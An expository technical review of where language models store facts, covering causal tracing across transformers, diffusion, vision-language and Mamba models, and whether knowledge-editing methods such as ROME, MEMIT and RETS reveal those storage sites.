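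In another test, the two prompts named the same subject but asked about different relations. EuroLLM often answered the English question in the other prompt's language, including in 256 of 415 pairs with Russian. At the layers where this happened, the final token's state specified the relation but not the language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation therefore seems to reach the final token first, followed by the language and then the answer. mT5 rarely answered the English question in the other prompt's language, and the relation and language seem to arrive in about the same layers.

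### Masked diffusion models

In a masked diffusion model, tokens can attend to text on both sides, so any token of "Space Needle" can draw on the whole name and on the relation. The causal mask therefore can't explain why the last subject token would be special, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

The masked diffusion study traced two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, alongside Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers added eight masked tokens to the end of each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first of them, in a single pass through the model. In all four models, they found an early site at the last subject token, mainly in early and middle MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in upper-layer attention. (The caption of the published maps gives the last of the eight masks as the late position, which is probably loose wording, since the researchers read the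 answer at the first.)

Of the two diffusion models, LLaDA is the better test of whether the pattern depends on a causal mask, because it learned from scratch by filling in blanks. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, so it may have inherited its early site, including the secondary effect of early attention that both models show. LLaDA's early site suggests that the last subject token can matter most even without a causal mask. The reason may be that the end of a name tends to be more informative, as a surname is, but the researchers didn't test this.

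They also checked the location by multiplying each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and by setting ten MLP outputs at a time to zero at the last subject token. Both sets of results correlated closely with those of causal tracing across layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. This agreement matters because Meng and colleagues found no such concentration when they applied integrated gradients, a related method, to GPT-2 XL.

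The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Lower confidence doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, the peak in LLaDA was 18% to 57% as high as in Llama, and the peak in Dream 41% to 72% as high as in Qwen. They conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and tokens. Two-way attention might also weaken the measured effect directly, because noise from the subject can spread to the tokens before it as well as after it, leaving more damage that restoring a single clean state can't repair.

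The strongest effect wasn't at the same token in every diffusion model tested. In DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter model that started from the weights of GPT-2 Medium, it was at the first subject token, though still in the early layers.

### Entities shown in images

A vision-language model can answer a question about a building in a picture even if the prompt doesn't name it. In the LLaVA design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small adapter maps these into the input space of an existing text model, where they take the place of word tokens. A prompt that shows the building instead of naming it has hundreds of image tokens but no last subject token.

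Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 vision-language models on factual questions about an entity shown in a picture, then compared their accuracy with accuracy on text versions that named the entity. They counted a question only if the model could identify the entity, so failures of recognition don't explain the results. Eleven models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 28% correctly, compared with 44% for its original text model, whereas Gemma 3 12B scored 40% in both cases.

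To find the layers involved, the researchers added noise to the name or the image tokens and used gradients to estimate each sublayer's effect, which is a faster approximation of causal tracing. They used 100 correctly answered questions for each model. They grouped all the entity's tokens together, so they couldn't separate the effect of a name's last token from that of the others.

When the text models received an entity's name, early MLPs and attention mattered at the entity's tokens, and middle and late sublayers of both kinds mattered at the final token. When three LLaVA-style models received a picture instead, only the middle and late sublayers at the final token mattered. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had far more training on images and text together, the early sublayers at the entity's tokens mattered too.

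Venhoff and colleagues propose that LLaVA-style models recognize the entity too late to use the early MLPs in which the text model recalls facts, the same kind of problem that Biran and colleagues suspected in two-step questions. To test this, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions for each vision-language model that it got wrong and its text model got right. They copied the text model's early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the vision-language model, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and copying the vision-language model's own later states back into earlier layers corrected 13%.

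This is causal evidence that the early MLP outputs lacked something, though the 35% is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one. They also chose the position where the copied outputs seemed most likely to push the model towards the text model's answer, which was correct for these questions. Early MLP outputs contain information about both the entity's identity and facts about it, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the model lacked.

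The researchers also trained probes to identify the pictured entity from the hidden states. Accuracy was poor in the early layers of the LLaVA-style models and rose sharply in the middle to late layers, but it was high throughout Gemma and Qwen. This fits their explanation, but the probes read the average state of the question's tokens, not the image tokens. Low accuracy in the early layers might mean that information about the entity reached the question's tokens late, even if the model had already recognized the entity at the image tokens.

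If late recognition is the problem, a model could avoid it by writing about the entity before answering, so that the early layers can process those words. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason this way, accuracy rose from 28% to 37% for LLaVA-1.5 13B and from 36% to 48% for Pixtral 12B. It fell from 19% to 18% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which often gave poorly structured responses to this prompt.

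### Mamba

Mamba has neither attention nor MLPs. Each of its layers is a single block, which carries information forward from earlier tokens by means of a convolution and a state-space model, a kind of running summary that the model updates at each token. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write the output of a block for one token as

o = W(s ⊗ g)

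Here s contains information from the current and earlier tokens, g is a gate that the block computes from the current token's state alone, and ⊗ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The matrix W then produces the output o, which the model adds to the hidden state. If Mamba divided the work as a transformer does, s might correspond to attention, and g or o to the MLPs.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" traced 400 facts in Mamba 2.8B, testing each token position separately. It replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise. Restoring hidden states had strong effects at the last subject token in early and middle layers and at the final token in late layers. The shift was abrupt, since restoring the last subject token's state had an effect up to layer 46 and almost none afterwards, when restoring the final token's state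 recovered the whole answer. In Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of similar size, the shift was less abrupt.

The components didn't divide as neatly between the two sites as in GPT-2 XL. The block's output o had strong effects at both sites, while s had strong effects only at the late site, much like GPT-2 XL's attention. The gate g had somewhat larger effects at the early site, but they were very weak. No component had strong effects only at the early site, as the MLPs did.

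Sen Sharma and colleagues then used the severing test. At the last subject token, freezing any of the three components greatly reduced the effect of restoring states below about layer 27. Freezing o reduced it the most, followed by g and then s. The architecture partly determines this ranking, because freezing o also blocks whatever s and g contribute. Since each block multiplies s by g before adding anything to the hidden state, there may be no separate component for recall. Recall can therefore happen at layers similar to those in a transformer even though the components differ.

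The noise used in the original experiments has raised doubts, but it isn't always necessary to find an early MLP site. Zhang and Nanda found hardly any MLP peak at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL when they substituted another name instead of adding noise. Sen Sharma and colleagues also substituted names, but found that the MLPs in Pythia 2.8B had effects at the early site and not at the late one. They used windows of ten layers, and these wider windows may have made the early site easier to see.

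## Do edits at a chosen token show where the fact is stored?

Causal tracing can't show directly which weights hold a fact, so Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by changing the weights. If middle-layer MLPs hold the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, a small change to one of them should be able to replace Seattle with Paris, however the question is worded, without changing the model's answers about other buildings. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this well on average. But because of how it works, ROME could succeed even if the old fact came from somewhere else in the model.

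### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters W, and its value is the MLP's output, Wk. (In the neuron-by-neuron view of an MLP, each neuron has a key and a value of its own.) To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. Choose the key. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the activations that enter W at "le" in layer 18, and average them. The result is k\*.
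2. Find the value. Run the prompt, replace the MLP's output at "le" with a trial vector, and adjust this vector until the model predicts "Paris". A second term in the optimization discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a building. The result is v\*.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

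Only the third step changes any weights. To derive the change, Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best least-squares fit to all the old pairs of keys and values. If the columns of K are the old keys and those of V the old values, then

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. Adding this condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, gives

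ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown old values:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)·k\*]

The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Nobody knows which keys the model learned in training, so the researchers estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles. The vectors came from all kinds of tokens, not only names. The scale of C doesn't matter because it cancels.

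### What the edit does to every other key

Multiplying the change by any other key k shows how the edit affects it:

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × [(C⁻¹k\*)·k] / [(C⁻¹k\*)·k\*]

The first factor is the full change from the old output to the new one, and it is the same vector for every key. The fraction is a single number that sets how much of that change applies to a particular key. It equals 1 for k\*.

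Suppose an MLP has two neurons and two outputs, where the first output pushes the model towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". The Space Needle's key is k\* = (2, 1), and W turns a key (a, b) into (2a, 0), so the Space Needle's old output is (4, 0). We want v\* = (0, 4), so the full change is (−4, 4). The first neuron is much more active than the second in ordinary text, with C = diag(4, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 2, so a key (a, b) receives (0.5a + b) / 2 of the full change.

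| Key | What might produce it | Output before | Fraction of the change | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | "Space Needle", averaged over texts | (4, 0) | 1 | (0, 4) |
| (2, 0.8) | "Space Needle" after some other sentence | (4, 0) | 0.9 | (0.4, 3.6) |
| (2, 0) | A museum in Seattle | (4, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 2) |
| (2, −1) | A stadium in Seattle | (4, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) |

After the edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris, leaves the stadium's location unchanged, and gives no clear answer for the museum. Without C, the stadium would receive 60% of the change and the museum 80%, because their keys match k\* in the first neuron. C gives that match less weight because the first neuron is active for much of ordinary text.

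The formula has no term for a token, so the edit acts wherever a key resembles k\*. If a page mentions the Space Needle three times, the edit acts at least three times. The chosen token only determines which key the method reads and, during the optimization, where the trial vector goes, although *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes the layer and the index of the last subject token as two parts of an "editing address".

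The formula also works regardless of what W contributed before the edit. In the example, the old output pushed towards Seattle. If it had been (0, 0) and a different layer had pushed towards Seattle, ROME would have looked for a v\* strong enough to outweigh that layer. So a successful edit shows that the MLP at layer 18 can supply an answer at "le" in a form that later layers use, but it doesn't show that this MLP supplied the old answer.

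### Edits at each layer and token

Meng and colleagues measured how often an edit on CounterFact made the new object more probable than the old one, both on the edited prompt and on paraphrases of it. They also measured how often the old object remained more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in the same city. When they took the key from the last subject token at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the scores were 100% on the edited prompts, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbouring subjects. The unedited model scored 78.1% on neighbouring subjects, so the edits lowered that score only slightly.

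The edits also affected text that depended on the fact only indirectly. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. It must have combined the new location with its existing association between Scotland and Loch Lomond.

The researchers then repeated the edits at every combination of layer and token, taking the key from the token being tested. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where the scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects both peaked in the middle layers. The paraphrase score was highest at layer 18. Keys from other tokens gave poor results on paraphrases, neighbouring subjects or both. The best region matched the early site from causal tracing, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

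The match between layers is more interesting than the result for tokens, which has a simpler explanation. A good key should be the same for every question about the Space Needle and different for everything else. The key at "le" comes closest because it reflects the whole name but none of the words that follow, whereas the key at "of" depends on how the question is worded. An editor should therefore work best at "le" even if the model retrieved the old fact at another token.

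Meng and colleagues also tried to edit attention. They fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all the heads in layer 33, close to where attention had its strongest effect at the final token, and kept each weight within 0.001 of its original value. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model reproduced the sentence it had been tuned on. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still generated text that described a symbol of France and mentioned Paris, while the model edited with ROME generated text that called the tower the symbol of Rome. For a prompt that began "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the ROME version continued with St. Peter's Basilica, while the version with edited attention continued with the Eiffel Tower.

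The researchers concluded that late attention controls which words come next, while the middle MLPs hold the fact. But their comparison changed both the component and the editing method. When they applied the same kind of constrained fine-tuning to an MLP, in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, the edited model scored 99.1% on the edited prompts but only 48.7% on paraphrases. Fine-tuning on one sentence may just teach the model that sentence, whichever weights it changes. A fairer test would have used the same method and the same layer for both components.

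### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results match when averaged across facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the match also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact at layer 5 of GPT-J and another at layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each one with ROME at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

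rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

They then used regression to measure how much of the variance in this score the layer and the tracing effect at that layer explained. The layer alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

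Hase and colleagues also used the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME takes its key, instead of the largest effect at any token. They found no positive correlation between this effect and edit success at any of the layers.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% doesn't show that choosing the right layer was crucial. If every edit scored 1 at eight layers and 0 at the ninth, the layer would explain all of the variance, although the choice among the first eight would make no difference. With ROME's scores so close to the maximum, there was also very little left for tracing to predict.

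Even without this ceiling, tracing adds little as a guide to editing. Scores for paraphrases varied more, but the layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbour scores, tracing added 0.9 percentage points of explained variance. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

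They also used ROME to lower the probability of the right answer, a test that might matter because removing "Seattle" could require finding it even if inserting "Paris" doesn't. Tracing again added essentially nothing. I find this result less decisive than it may seem, because ROME still writes a new output vector, which could suppress "Seattle" by outweighing the old fact without deleting it. The largest gain from tracing in any variant was 3.2 points, when they fine-tuned five layers to produce the right answer even with noise on the subject, which is close to what causal tracing measures.

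Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model accumulates in five or ten other layers. This fits the derivation of ROME, where v\* can be any vector that produces the new answer. On their account, tracing shows which states carry the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer, so the two results can differ without either being wrong.

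Their results most strongly challenge the claim about layers. They accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token and that ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. They add in a footnote that a regression over individual facts would be stronger evidence that tracing predicts the best token, but they didn't run one. Such a test could use exceptions like Mitsubishi Electric, for which the decisive token in the trace was "Mitsubishi". If tracing predicts the best token for each fact, a key from "Mitsubishi" should work better than one from "Electric". Editing with that key would probably also change the model's answers about other Mitsubishi companies, which again would reflect what the key contains.

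### The best token in newer models

Later comparisons of token positions also report averages over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* edited several models with MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style update over several layers. In Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion models, edits were again most effective at the last subject token. For three other diffusion models, the paper's table gives the share of edited prompts for which the model produced the new object.

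| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 8B | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

DiffuGPT-m is the most informative case because its strongest tracing effect was at the first subject token. Edits there succeeded for only 62% of the prompts, compared with 91% at the last subject token. So the best token for editing can differ from the one tracing identifies, even on average. The developers conclude only that tracing and editing agree on a broader region, the early layers within the subject's name.

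The table probably exaggerates the advantage of the last subject token. For these three models, the researchers chose the layers where edits at that token worked best, all in the lower half of the network, then tried the other tokens at the same layers. Edits at the answer position might work much better in higher layers, after attention has brought the subject's information to that position.

The best layers to edit also depend on the model. In LLaDA 8B, edit success and tracing effects rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream 7B the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had faded. The researchers therefore chose layers by trying edits in each range instead of relying on the trace.

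*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) also tunes the choice of token, trying MEMIT at the subject, the verb and the object of short commonsense sentences and keeping whichever works best on a validation set. For ordinary facts, the last subject token has remained the standard choice. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still defines the key at that token, on the grounds that this is empirically the most effective choice.

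### Why an edit can change the subject's other facts

Because of the causal mask, the key at "le" doesn't depend on the words that follow. This makes "le" a good source for the key, but it also means the edited MLP adds exactly the same push towards Paris in "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened in the year". Whether the model then answers "Paris" to the second prompt depends on how well the later layers select the requested attribute. ROME's only direct protection is the term that preserves predictions after "Space Needle is a", which covers one prompt.

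Liu and colleagues report that after an edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona. Meng and colleagues had noticed something similar. When they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL sometimes stopped describing it as a game and wrote that Microsoft had used it as a standard for Microsoft Office.

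To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues wrote extra prompts about other properties of each edited subject. They counted how often the model's former top answer was still more probable than the inserted object. By construction, the unedited models score 100%. After ROME edits, the score was 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama 2 7B. So in GPT-2 XL, the inserted object became more probable than the former answer to an unrelated question more than half of the time. The score can miss some damage because it compares only those two answers. If "FC Barcelona" remains more probable than "Chinese", the edit passes, even if "Shanghai Shenhua" is now more probable than both.

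The key also explains why an edit doesn't affect some prompts. A reversed prompt such as "The most famous tower in Paris is the" doesn't contain the Space Needle's name, so no position has a key like k\*. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction and that changing the reversed statement takes a second edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on reversed statements and synonyms and found much lower scores for both than on the edited sentences. It concludes that ROME changes an association between particular words, not what one would normally call knowledge. I think that describes the edit fairly, though unedited models may also store the two directions separately.

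If the causal mask is responsible for these limits, a model without one should have different keys. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found this in LLaDA 8B. Attention in its first layer brings the wording of the relation into the subject's state, and the early MLPs then process the combination. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation in that layer, 84% of the layer's causal effect remained. A key taken from one sentence therefore matches other wordings less well. Guo and colleagues averaged keys over versions of the sentence with different words masked. They also installed a second association in the reverse direction, with the key taken from the object. On one benchmark, correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, whereas published editors designed for GPT-style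 models gained less than three points.

### Edits at the final token

In a GPT-style model, an editing method can account for the relation by taking the key from a token after the subject. Liu and colleagues did this with RETS, which follows the steps of ROME but takes the key from the final token in a higher layer. They used layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama 2 7B. By these layers, the final token's state favours objects of the right kind, such as cities, and attention could already have brought in information about the subject.

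At the final token, "of", much of the key reflects the request for a city, so the keys for different buildings resemble one another. Liu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between the final-token keys of prompts with different subjects and the same relation, and 0.39 between those of paraphrases of the same fact. An edit with a final-token key should therefore spread to the wrong buildings more easily than to paraphrases about the right one.

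To limit this, they added a constraint based on the subject. They collected final-token keys from 20,000 other CounterFact prompts, put them in a matrix P, and replaced C in the formula with C + PPᵀ. The added term works like the large first entry of C in the two-neuron example. Directions that many subjects share now get less weight, so other subjects receive a smaller fraction of the change.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns show how often the model still preferred the old answer where it should have.

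| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
| ROME, last subject token | 100% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS, final token | 100% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| RETS without the subject constraint | 100% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |

Moving the key to the final token protects the subject's other facts, as one would expect if the key contains the relation. But without the constraint, the edit changes the same fact about many other subjects, and the score on those subjects falls from 78.6% to 35.1%. In GPT-J it falls further, from 83.7% to 23.7%. The constraint recovers most of this loss, but RETS still scores well below ROME on paraphrases.

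The constraint made the generated text more repetitive, lowering the fluency score from 626.1 to 577.4 in GPT-2 XL. It may also look better here than it would elsewhere, because the 20,000 prompts come from the same dataset as the test facts. When Liu and colleagues used these keys for edits on another dataset, zsRE, RETS succeeded on 83.5% of the edited prompts, compared with 99.8% for ROME.

Liu and colleagues present RETS as support for their view that the model extracts the answer from what it recalls about the relation at the final token. But in GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the answer to every edited prompt by editing layer 18 with the subject's key, and RETS did the same by editing layer 36 with the final token's key. If a successful edit revealed where the fact was stored, these results would place it in both layers. The edits' side effects are more informative because they show which prompts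 produce similar keys at each token. That reveals what the model represents at the subject and at the end of the prompt, but not which weights originally linked the Space Needle to Seattle.

### Long answers and two-step questions

Some edits need several keys, such as when the new answer is a paragraph or a piece of code instead of "Paris". A single vector at the subject would have to influence hundreds of later tokens, and its influence weakens with distance. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even leading editing methods perform poorly on answers longer than about 100 tokens.

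Their method splits the new text into chunks, either at a fixed length or at the ends of sentences. It gives the model the question and the chunks so far, then adjusts the hidden state at the last token of the current chunk so that the model produces the next one. After repeating this for each chunk, it updates the weights by least squares, much as ROME and MEMIT do. Because of the causal mask, a change at the end of one chunk can't affect the text before it. On tests with texts of up to 458 tokens, the method improved editing accuracy by an average of 21.5% over earlier methods, including MEMIT and UnKE.

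AnyEdit takes its keys from the points where the editor chooses to split the text. If the editor splits a poem at the end of each sentence, the new weights will respond to the states at those points. A different split would create different keys for the same poem, so editing at the sentence ends gives little reason to think the model already stored the poem there.

An edit that uses a key from the subject's name can also fail on two-step questions. Suppose an editor changes the model's answer for John Lennon's spouse, using the key at "Lennon". The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't contain that name, so the edit takes effect only if the model forms a similar key elsewhere. Biran and colleagues found evidence that the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" and looks up his spouse at the final token, often in higher layers. If so, an edit meant to work for both kinds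 of question probably needs a second key, taken from the final token of two-step prompts, and a change to the MLPs in those higher layers.
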